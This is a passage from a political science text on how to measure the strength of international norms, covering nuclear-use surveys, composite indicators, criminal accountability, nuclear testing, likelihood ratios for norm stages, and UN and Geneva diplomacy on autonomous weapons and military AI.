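In the archives, American leaders often cited world opinion as a constraint, which is a reason to study foreign publics. Schwartz (2024) traces this belief to documents such as NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper that predicted nuclear war would trouble Western Europeans more than Americans. Schwartz tested the belief with experiments in the United States and India, varying which country used the bomb. According to a summary in Lawfare, 37 to 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when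 an ally or partner carried out the strike than when their own government did. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents didn't have to worry about direct retaliation.

If these results are right, leaders may have overestimated how strongly people in friendly countries would object. The mistake would still have restrained them, but a norm that depends on a mistaken belief about other people's views could collapse quickly once a government tests it.

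In 2022, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the American experiments to Britain, France and Israel, and found considerable willingness to support nuclear strikes in all three. The weak taboo is therefore not unique to the United States, though India and these three countries are all nuclear-armed democracies. People in states without nuclear weapons, which have the most to gain from the norm, could well answer differently.

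Experimental evidence on officials is scarcer. Reid Pauly (2018) used declassified records of Cold War war games in which American officials and military officers played out crises, and found them generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Like the surveys, the games were hypothetical, but the players had relevant experience and had to defend their choices to colleagues. Together with Tannenwald's documents, the games suggest that the norm was stronger among officials than it appears to be among voters in the surveys. However, the games date from a different era and often involved an enemy that could retaliate.

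### How much do the surveys prove?

The surveys can't refute Tannenwald's account of what presidents and their advisers believed, because voters don't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and international norms hold mainly among states. They do bear on one mechanism she proposes, leaders' fear of a public outcry. Public attitudes may also matter to other governments. Sukin and Seitz (2026) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* that these attitudes affect the credibility of nuclear threats, especially in democracies.

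Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that the fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes, and instead built an experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In a real crisis, citizens would also hear arguments from both sides. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the military chiefs in the 2017 story gave no opinion, whereas many foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a strike. Sagan and Valentino addressed this problem in a 2025 article on conflicting arguments. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, Sagan's research center at Stanford, reports their finding that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they encounter in press reports. The percentages are therefore better evidence that opinion can change than of how many people would support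 a real attack.

A deeper problem is that an internalized norm keeps people from thinking of an option, while these experiments describe the option, list its benefits and ask people to choose. A better test of internalization would describe the war and ask what the president should do, without listing any options. If almost nobody mentioned nuclear weapons, but half accepted them once they appeared on a list, the norm would be keeping the option from coming to mind without making most people reject it when it is offered.

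Institutions can control the list of options in the same way. In 1991 the war plans for the Gulf contained no nuclear options, so an officer who wanted one would have had to ask for it. A norm can restrain a government in this way even if most voters, or the president, don't hold it. This protection is limited in the United States, where the president alone can order a nuclear strike and can ask for new options. The jump from 27.6 to 40 percent also shows how much could depend on which options an adviser presents.

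*Nuclear Shibboleths* criticizes the survey literature for sorting every motive as either "rationalist" or "normative", which hides the different reasons people can have for the same restraint. The difference would matter if states acquired accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that killed few civilians. People who object to mass killing might accept such a weapon, while people who object to anything nuclear would not. Cohen's audience in 1965 mostly objected to anything nuclear, whereas the 169 people who changed their minds in the Iran experiment probably object to mass killing.

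### When private beliefs differ from public statements

During the Cold War, the United States publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, and it resisted any legal ban on first use. A researcher relying on official statements would have coded the government as rejecting the norm against first use. But Robert McNamara later said that as defense secretary he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that they had agreed. Dean Rusk, their secretary of state, wrote that he would not have taken part in ordering a first strike, except possibly against a massive invasion of Western Europe. They could not have said so publicly at the time without undermining the threat.

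Surveys about past decisions can overstate how far a norm has been internalized, because condemning a decision made seventy years ago is easier than giving up an advantage in a war that feels current. The National Interest reports that American approval of the Hiroshima bombing fell from 85 percent in 1945 to 45 percent in 2015, which suggests the slow spread of a moral norm. Yet when Sagan and Valentino gave Americans much the same choice with Iran as the enemy, a majority preferred to drop the bomb.

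Archives are the better source on why officials held back, but they open late. The US government kept Dulles's admission that "we could not use an A-bomb" secret until December 1996, more than forty years after he made it. Researchers can run a survey in a week, but they have to rely on interviews, leaks and war games to learn what officials now regard as unthinkable.

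## Combining indicators that disagree

Presidential archives and opinion surveys support different conclusions about the norm against using nuclear weapons, and indicators conflict like this for most norms. Many governments may join a treaty while few comply with it, or a norm may have wide support even though the law is badly written. Several scholars have therefore proposed composite measures, which combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment of a norm's strength. These measures can also give different results, because they include different evidence.

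### What the composite measures count

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, measures a norm's strength by three criteria. These are specificity (how clearly a rule tells actors what to do), durability (how long the rule has existed and how well it has survived challenges) and concordance. Legro applied them to the rules that governments wrote between the world wars on submarines, the bombing of cities and poison gas. In the Second World War, navies soon broke the submarine rule although it was very precise, while the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other. Legro concluded that the organizational cultures of the armed forces explained this better than the strength of the norms did. To make this comparison, he kept wartime compliance out of his measure of strength.

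Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, define strength as "the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea" and use two indicators of it, international concordance and international institutionalization. According to Stimmer, they assess concordance from how international organizations and campaign groups refer to a norm in their reports and how these organizations respond to violations. Stimmer objects that states' reactions matter at least as much. The measure may also rise when a norm is in trouble. If a government announced that it would resume torturing prisoners, human rights groups would mention the norm against torture much more often, and nearly all their references would support it.

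Deitelhoff and Zimmermann devised the widely used scheme that combines concordance, third-party reactions, compliance and implementation. Dal Mastio and Panizza explain that these cover both a norm's *validity* (its acceptance in discussion) and its *facticity* (its influence on behavior). Stimmer thinks this broad measure suits a norm's whole history but not a single dispute, for which the researcher should ask how the dispute changed the norm's precision and the situations it covers. In 2001, for example, the United States and Brazil disagreed over whether international patent rules allowed governments to license cheap HIV drugs. That November, trade ministers in Doha agreed that HIV could justify such licenses, so a researcher would have found that a norm still confused in the summer was clearer by the end of the year.

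Simmons and Jo measure the *diversity of support*. They argue that a norm is stronger when its supporters differ in culture, interests and power, and when they include citizens and armed groups as well as governments.

| Measure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legro | Specificity, durability, concordance | Compliance in the cases he wants to explain |
| Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon | International concordance and institutionalization | Compliance and most domestic evidence |
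| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Concordance, third-party reactions, compliance, implementation | The views of ordinary citizens |
| Simmons and Jo | Support from varied states, organizations, publics and institutions | A fixed rule for weighting the different supporters |

How strong a norm appears can depend on the measure used. The norm against torture appears stronger on Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's measure, which includes treaties and committees, than on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's, which also includes how police treat prisoners. The norm against mercenaries would rate lower on Legro's measure because its legal definition is unusable.

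### Trials and truth commissions

Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon test their measure on two norms about what a country should do after a dictatorship or war. *Legal accountability* requires putting those responsible for atrocities on trial, and *truth-seeking* requires establishing and publishing what happened, usually through a truth commission. They find that legal accountability became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong, while truth-seeking became one later and is still weak.

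Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon avoid mistaking a common practice for a norm by measuring expectations instead of counting truth commissions. A count would suggest an earlier date. Argentina's new civilian government created a commission on the disappeared in 1983, a decade before the UN set up its tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. But a government can set up a commission because trials might provoke a coup, without believing that every country in its position ought to have one.

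The second indicator, institutionalization, may understate the strength of truth-seeking, however. Legal accountability needs permanent institutions, and since 2002 it has had the International Criminal Court. A truth commission closes after publishing its report. Researchers would therefore count fewer international institutions for truth-seeking even if governments expected truth commissions as firmly as they expect trials. This makes the difference in concordance better evidence than the difference in institutionalization that truth-seeking is the weaker norm.

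### Who supports international criminal law?

Simmons and Jo study a norm closely related to legal accountability, that individuals should answer for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. They give several reasons to look for diverse support. Critics can't easily dismiss a norm as a European preference if it has defenders on every continent. Threats to enforce it are also more credible when some supporters have the means to carry them out.

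Another reason is familiar from finance, where an investor who owns shares in unrelated industries is unlikely to lose everything at once. Suppose a norm has 60 supporting states, and each has a 10 percent chance of facing a crisis in the next decade that makes it abandon the norm. If the crises are independent, the norm will probably lose about six supporters, and the chance that it loses 20 or more is less than one in a million. If all 60 states are exposed to the same crisis, the norm has a 10 percent chance of losing all of them. The departure of five states from the Mine Ban Convention fits this argument, because all five feared the same neighbor.

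International criminal law had some unexpected support. The Security Council created the Yugoslav tribunal unanimously in 1993, although Russia had close ties to Serbia. China and the United States abstained when the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court in 2005, but both voted to refer Libya in 2011. In a 2005 Gallup poll of 67 countries, about 45 percent of respondents supported the court and 13 percent viewed it negatively, although many knew little about it.

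The Kenyan government campaigned against the International Criminal Court after it charged Uhuru Kenyatta, who became president in 2013. Even so, 61 percent of Kenyans agreed that the court's prosecutions were important for fighting impunity. Support varied by ethnicity and party. As many as 87 percent of the Luo, who mostly opposed Kenyatta, supported the court, compared with 34 to 44 percent of his Kikuyu and Kalenjin supporters. Some people's answers probably reflected their opinion of the president as much as their opinion of international justice.

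Rebel groups are a harder test, because following the laws of war can mean giving up a military advantage. Simmons and Jo found that about 60 of the roughly 300 groups active between 1980 and 2015 had made some humanitarian commitment, so the norm reached well beyond governments. But the study's archive holds no commitment from about four in five groups, and those that made one may have done so to gain foreign recognition.

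The clearest sign of narrow support came in May 2014, when France proposed that the Security Council refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. Simmons and Jo count 58 sponsors, less than a third of the UN's members and less than half of the court's. They classify nearly 70 percent of the sponsors as European, a figure they get by subtracting the other regions from the total. It is approximate because they mention six sponsors from sub-Saharan Africa but name only five. Even so, support was narrower than in the 1990s, when 26 of the 56 states (46 percent) in the "Like-Minded Group" that pushed to create the court were European.

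The vote on the draft suggests broader support. Russia and China vetoed it, but the other thirteen members of the Council voted in favor, including Chad, Nigeria, Rwanda, Jordan, Argentina and Chile. Only four of the thirteen were European. A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about the breadth of support by counting the sponsors, who were willing to campaign for the referral, or all the governments that accepted it in the vote. Some governments may also have seen little point in sponsoring a resolution that Russia was certain to veto.

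Simmons and Jo conclude that the core norm is robust but that governments still dispute how to apply it, especially whether the court may try sitting presidents. This conclusion depends on distinguishing challenges to a norm's validity from challenges to its application. By their own test, a norm is fragile if varied actors challenge it, and the court's opponents have included the United States, Russia, China, India, Kenya and the African Union. They still consider the norm robust because none of them claimed that people should be free to commit genocide.

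Later research is less optimistic. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from Within*, find that African opposition to the duty to prosecute became more radical and spread to the wider system of international criminal accountability, while American opposition to the ban on torture did not spread in this way. They attribute the difference to hierarchy. The International Criminal Court operates in a very unequal setting, where permanent members of the Security Council that haven't joined the court can vote to refer other countries to it. Torture disputes go mostly to treaty committees, where states are on a more equal footing.

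The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Simmons and Jo mostly describe how widely people accept the norm, while Lesch and colleagues describe how a dispute over it developed. A norm can still have broad support while disagreement about its application becomes more serious, and Simmons and Jo saw hints of this.

### Nuclear testing

The norm against nuclear test explosions is especially hard to classify because a researcher could cite good evidence that it is strong, weak or beginning to fail.

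From 1945 to 1996, governments exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices in tests, an average of about 40 a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Since then, the only states to test openly have been India and Pakistan, both in 1998, and North Korea, six times between 2006 and 2017.

Treaty records are harder to interpret. About 178 states, roughly nine in ten, have ratified the treaty, yet it is not in force. All 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations must ratify it first, and nine of them have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the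 United States. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France now fully support the treaty by this measure.

Governments have reacted strongly to most violations. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests and unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first test. Russia and China supported those sanctions although both had reasons to protect the North Korean government. The treaty's supporters have built a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six North Korean tests. But inspectors can't demand access to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

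In late October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin told Russian officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations. That autumn the United States also voted against the UN's annual resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a small test explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had not detected a test. As of that month, neither the United States nor Russia had followed these statements with an announced test explosion.

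The composite measures would respond differently to these events. Legro's would probably change least, since nearly thirty years of restraint and about 178 ratifications would far outweigh a few months of statements. Its specificity score would be somewhat lower, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion and governments have accused each other of tests too small to detect easily. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's measure might rise if international organizations responded with many statements defending the ban. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's would show weaker concordance but unchanged compliance. Simmons and Jo's would show that support comes from every region but from few of the states that have nuclear weapons, a problem that existed long before October 2025.

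Compliance is also weaker evidence of a norm's strength when a state gives up little by not testing. The United States carried out over 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so American weapons designers have far more data, and they can use computer simulations to maintain existing weapons. If everyone resumed testing, China would probably learn more than the United States would. Complying was harder for states that were still developing their weapons, and India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested.

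The excuses are better evidence that the norm still matters. Trump presented American testing as a response to testing by others, Wright said there would be no explosions, and China denied the accusation against it. None of them argued that states may test whenever they like. But Trump's open proposal to test suggests that he had not internalized the norm. Most of the world has accepted the ban on testing, while the United States and Russia seem to treat their restraint as conditional on what their rivals do.

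### Where the indicators conflict

Nuclear testing is not unusual. In each case below, a researcher who used only one kind of evidence could have reached the wrong conclusion.

| Norm | Evidence that it is strong | Evidence that it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| No antipersonnel land mines | 162 parties in December 2026 | Five exits, all by states near Russia |
| No possession of nuclear weapons | 74 parties by September 2025, none of them armed | No nuclear-armed state has joined |
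| No nuclear test explosions | Few tests since 1996, strong reactions to them | Treaty not in force, American and Russian statements |
| No use of nuclear weapons | No use since 1945, officials' private reluctance | Many citizens accept use in survey experiments |
| No torture | Wide treaty membership, violators deny or excuse it | Many member states still torture |
| No mercenaries | Governments agree in condemning them | The legal definition is nearly useless |
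| Responsibility to protect | Agreed wording in many resolutions | States dispute who may intervene, and when |
| Accountability for atrocities | Tribunals, national laws, public support | Major powers outside the court, African opposition |

One cause of these conflicts is the delay between ratifying a treaty and passing a law to apply it. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo both ratified the International Criminal Court's statute in 2002, but Uganda did not pass such a law until 2010, and the Democratic Republic of Congo did not until January 2016. A researcher who compared treaties with domestic laws in 2009 would have found a conflict in both countries that later disappeared.

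A norm's decline may also show up in some indicators before others. A president can announce a new policy in an afternoon, but leaving the Mine Ban Convention takes at least six months, and repealing a law may take years. If speeches have turned against a norm while its treaties and laws remain in place, the treaties and laws may just not have changed yet. To check this, researchers should put the evidence in date order instead of averaging it by decade. Speeches don't always change first, though. Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty two years before Putin asked for proposals on nuclear testing, and as of early 2026 it had not announced a test.

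Indicators also disagree when they describe different people. Foreign ministries write speeches, parliaments pass laws, and police officers decide how to treat a suspect. The Kenyan government campaigned against the court, while the poll showed that most Kenyans supported its prosecutions. Both indicators were accurate, one for the government and the other for the public. When this happens, the researcher should find out who can act on the norm. Kenyan voters could punish their government for leaving the court, but they could not make officials hand over evidence, and the case against Kenyatta collapsed in 2014 largely because officials withheld it.

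Finally, governments can express support for a norm just for show. Simmons and Jo acknowledge that support may be strategic, since almost no government wants others to think it favors genocide. Evidence of support is more convincing when the government takes a risk by providing it. In the early 2000s, the United States pressed countries to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Simmons and Jo cite research by Judith Kelley, who found that members of the court with a strong rule of law tended to refuse. Refusing risked angering the United States, so it is better evidence of support than a speech about justice.

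Statistical models can't easily resolve these conflicts. Models like Girard's avoid relying on a single indicator, but they usually assume that all the indicators reflect one underlying quantity. If laws reflect what parliament wants and arrests reflect what the police want, a single estimate of the country's acceptance may not describe either one's position.

### Comparing stages with the likelihood ratio

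The composite measures describe a norm's strength, so a further step is needed to place it in the life cycle. The researcher can ask how much more probable each piece of evidence would be if the norm were in one stage than if it were in another. This comparison is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = *P*(evidence | stage A) / *P*(evidence | stage B).

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favors neither stage, however reliable it is. A ratio of 5 favors stage A, and a ratio of 1/5 favors stage B equally strongly. The researcher starts with the odds of stage A over stage B that seemed reasonable before looking at the evidence and multiplies them by each ratio.

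For example, the five original nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may have internalized the norm against nuclear testing, or they may still be in the cascade stage, in which reputation and pressure keep them from testing. The probabilities below are invented, but a researcher could defend them.

| Evidence | Probability if internalized | Probability if still in cascade | Ratio |
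|---|---|---|---|
| About nine-tenths of all states have ratified | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| None of the five has openly tested since 1996 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| An American president announces tests | 5% | 30% | 0.17 |
| His energy secretary rules out explosions | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

If the two stages seemed equally likely at first, the odds of internalization are now 1.06 × 1.5 × 0.17 × 1.2, or about 0.32 to 1, which is a probability of 24 percent. The treaty count barely matters, because most states would have ratified in either case. Trump's announcement matters most, because American leaders would be unlikely to make it if they had internalized the norm.

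Another researcher might object that this president often announces things his government doesn't carry out, and might have done so here even if most of the officials around him had internalized the norm. Raising the 5 percent to 15 percent would change the ratio from one-sixth to one-half and increase the probability of internalization from 24 to 49 percent. The two researchers would then know exactly what they disagree about and could look for evidence on it, such as whether weapons laboratories received orders to prepare an explosion.

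Multiplying the ratios works only if each probability takes the earlier evidence into account. Suppose the first researcher adds Putin's order to draft test proposals and gives it a ratio of one-sixth as well. The probability of internalization would fall from 24 to 5 percent. But Putin was responding to Trump, so the researcher should estimate how likely the order was once Trump had spoken. If that probability was 60 percent with the norm internalized and 70 percent without, the probability of internalization falls only to 21 percent. It is just as easy to mistake a treaty, a vote and a speech for separate evidence when all three come from one decision in a foreign ministry.

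The calculation should also account for incentives, since a donor's reward for passing a law moves the ratio toward 1. A researcher who is unsure of a probability can try a range of values, and if every reasonable value favors the same stage, the exact number doesn't matter much.

These calculations can look more precise than they are, because nobody has a large sample of norms with known stages from which to estimate the probabilities. Their main use is to make researchers think about how the evidence would look if they were wrong. Someone who believes a norm is in its cascade stage, for instance, has to consider whether a campaign that was about to stall would have produced the same run of ratifications.

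### When to avoid a single stage

Sometimes the evidence conflicts because no single stage describes the norm, which can happen when groups of states are at different stages. The norm against nuclear testing has spread through most of the world, and it is past the "emerging" stage in the many countries where nobody has proposed a test. However, some nuclear powers comply only conditionally, and the United States has not internalized the norm.

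Some parts of a norm may also be more widely accepted than others. Almost every government agrees that genocide should be punished, but many reject the claim that an international court may arrest a sitting president. Averaging the two would suggest moderate acceptance of both. Researchers should assess them separately and say which one they mean.

When leaders and citizens differ, as they seem to on the use of nuclear weapons, the leaders' views should determine the norm's present stage, while citizens' views are more relevant to how long the norm will last.

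Sometimes the norm probably does have a single stage, but the evidence can't identify it. If a researcher estimates a 40 percent chance of emergence, 35 percent of cascade and 25 percent of internalization, reporting only "emergence" is more likely to be wrong than right. It would be more useful to publish all three probabilities and say which further observation would best distinguish the stages.

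One way to test a stage label is to ask whether it would help someone predict how states will react to the next violation. For nuclear testing, the label would need to cover both Austria, which ratified the test-ban treaty in 1998, and Russia, which has threatened to answer an American test with its own. If Austria would condemn an American test and Russia would respond by testing too, the label "cascade" would hide the difference that matters most for that prediction.

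## The record on restraint in military AI

Governments have proposed two limits on artificial intelligence in war, one on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves and one on AI's role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each is an *AI restraint norm*, a proposed standard under which states refrain from building or using some kind of AI. Votes, negotiations and military policies provide evidence on both, but evidence on compliance is scarce because outsiders can rarely tell how much a machine decided.

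### The two candidate norms

The first norm is that a state should not use a weapon that selects and attacks targets unless people keep real control over the attack. Many supporters want two tiers of rules, with a ban on systems that people can't adequately control and regulations for the rest. By Jurkovich's definition, the norm has an "ought" and an actor, but the action is still vague. Control could mean that a soldier approves each target, watches the weapon and stops it if necessary, or only chooses the area and hours in which it may attack. Governments that disagree about which of these is enough can all say they favor human control.

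The second norm is that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It applies to only the nine states that have them, and a violation would be easier to define, since a person either makes the decision or doesn't. A government could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or draft options for a president.

Neither norm directly covers software that recommends targets for people to approve, although people who approve targets very quickly may have little control over the decision.

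### Two series of UN votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice. Its First Committee, in which every member state has a seat, usually votes in early November, and the full Assembly, or plenary, votes in December. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, proposed by Austria and other states, in 2023 and has adopted more since.

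| Year | First Committee (yes-no-abstain) | Share in favor | Plenary (yes-no-abstain) | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164-5-8 | 93% | 152-4-11 | 91% |
| 2024 | 161-3-13 | 91% | 166-3-15 | 90% |
| 2025 | 156-5-8 | 92% | 164-6-7 | 93% |

Support for the norm appears to decline in the First Committee votes but jump in 2024 in the plenary votes. Most of this difference comes from attendance. Only 167 states voted in the plenary on December 22, 2023, shortly before the holidays, compared with 184 a year later. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) names five states, including Botswana and Grenada, whose yes votes raised the 2024 total from 161 in committee to 166 in plenary. In 2025, only 169 states voted in the committee, eight fewer than in the plenary. Among states that voted, the share in favor stayed between 90 and 93 percent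 in both the committee and the plenary.

In 2026, yes votes in the First Committee rose to 163, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty.

The share was stable, but there were some important changes in how states voted. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2025. India, Mali and Niger voted against in the 2023 committee but not in the 2025 plenary. Poland and Argentina supported the first resolution but abstained in 2025. Russia and Belarus opposed the resolution in both years, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Project Ploughshares' *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* connects some of the early abstentions to arms industries, noting that Israel has developed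 drone swarms and that Türkiye exports armed drones.

Losing the United States matters more than gaining several states without such weapons, because the United States is a critical state for this norm. But the vote may be weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. In the same session, the Trump administration opposed a broader resolution on military AI. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that the United States cast the only vote against two of the resolution's operative paragraphs while joining the majority on another. This suggests a general change in American policy toward UN texts on military AI.

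The resolutions have also asked for little, and a government could vote for each one without accepting any limit on its weapons. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report but did not call for negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* points out. The 2024 resolution set up two days of informal talks in New York. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, a few heavily armed states had insisted on narrowing the resolution. In 2025 the Assembly asked for work on "elements for an instrument" with a view to future negotiations.

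Sponsoring a resolution takes a little more commitment than voting for it, and sponsorship fell. Counting Austria, 43 states sponsored the 2023 text, 27 the 2024 text and 31 the 2025 text, according to lists Stop Killer Robots published at the time of the committee votes. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were on the first list but not the third. Sponsor data also need checking, because the UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names Russia and China as additional sponsors, although Russia voted against the text and China abstained. This is probably a cataloguing error, but a program that collected sponsors automatically would record Russia as a champion of the norm.

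### The Geneva decision

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In September 2026 its expert group finished three years of work by agreeing on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step toward treaty talks. The experts affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version omits ethics, the design and development of weapons, and the requirements that a system be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

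Support for negotiating binding rules was growing at the same time. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, or 39 percent of the UN's members, which is above the one-third threshold. Seventy of these states were parties to the CCW and made up a majority of its members. But these governments had agreed to negotiate a rule, which is a smaller step than adopting one.

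The parties met again from November 16 to 21, 2026, to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which favors a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the draft mentioned a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

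The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up rules and that the parties have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

Because the talks required consensus, a single government could have forced this outcome even if the other 127 had wanted a treaty. The final text is therefore poor evidence of how many states support the norm. The positions governments took during the talks are more useful, though they were not always consistent. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), relaying the Guardian, includes France and Germany among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Two weeks after that report,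 Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also relaying the Guardian, lists both among governments that resisted a new law and preferred a nonbinding agreement. Either they changed their position or they were willing to start negotiations without promising to accept the result. In either case, it would be a mistake to count them as firm supporters.

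Some opponents argued that international humanitarian law is already sufficient. They accepted that the law limits autonomous weapons and rejected only the need for a new treaty. In Stimmer's terms, this is norm recognition, in which governments agree on the frame but not the claim. That label somewhat overstates their agreement here, since the dispute over whether a weapon must be predictable suggests that the two sides also disagree about what human control requires.

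### Fewer endorsements at the summits

Governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce nonbinding declarations. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. About 60 endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them, Reuters reported.

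The drop from 60 to 35 signatories is not clear evidence of a retreat, because the three documents differed. Some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the 2026 text, and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its allies had made others hesitate. A government that signed in 2024 but declined in 2026 may have kept the same views but objected to a more demanding text. The summits also cover military AI in general, much of which has nothing to do with attacking targets. The clearest finding is the refusal of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, since the United States had signed twice before and China once.

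### What military policies require

American policy dates from a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many new systems before the military develops or deploys them. It does not require a person to approve each attack. The policy is institutionalized, with a staff and procedures, but it implements a weaker norm than most campaigners want. A researcher who coded only whether a country had a policy on human judgment would miss that the norm is weaker.

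China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It defined such weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. Among other things, a weapon counted only if nobody could switch it off. Such a ban would resemble the treaties that Downs and colleagues call shallow.

The United States is also building an institution to use these technologies. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon plans a new command to unite its drone efforts. The memo is dated November 30, nine days after the Geneva decision, and sets a goal for the command to start operating by October 1, 2027. Many military drones have a human pilot, so the command does not in itself violate the norm. But it will have a budget, officers with careers to pursue, and an interest in showing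 that autonomy works, while no American agency has a comparable interest in limiting autonomy.

### Reported uses and the reasons for them

Public reports establish that armies use weapons with some autonomy, but they seldom establish how much. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely rolled out. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes such weapons as a reality in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating this way.

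These reports are hard to verify because the same drone can often fly under human control or on its own, and the wreckage looks the same. Jamming gives militaries a strong reason to want autonomy. If the enemy cuts the radio link in the last few hundred meters, a drone that can recognize its target may still hit it. If a pilot chose a tank as the target before losing contact, some governments would say that a human made the decision. Others might worry that the drone could lock on to an ambulance beside the tank.

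When software selects targets for human approval, a researcher also can't tell whether that approval amounts to control without knowing how many people review the targets and what they can see. Bot Mutiny's report on the Geneva talks repeats the Guardian's statement that Israel and the United States used AI-enabled targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. It also mentions investigative reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while a hundred people working in parallel would have six minutes.

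Defenders of autonomy usually say that it is lawful, that greater precision can spare civilians, or that people react too slowly to stop incoming missiles. These justifications take protecting civilians as the standard, so they support humanitarian law but not a separate norm of human control. A machine could meet that standard by killing fewer civilians than a soldier would. Reactions to reported uses have also been weak. Brazil's delegate in Geneva said that autonomous weapons "are already in use", but did not accuse any particular state. By Jurkovich's test, a norm needs identifiable violators whom others criticize, and the norm of human control has had few.

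### Norms made by weapons practice

Armies might set norms for military AI before diplomats do. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that research on norms pays too much attention to public deliberation. They think norms can also arise from practice, as engineers, soldiers and officials work out what counts as a proper way to build and use a weapon.

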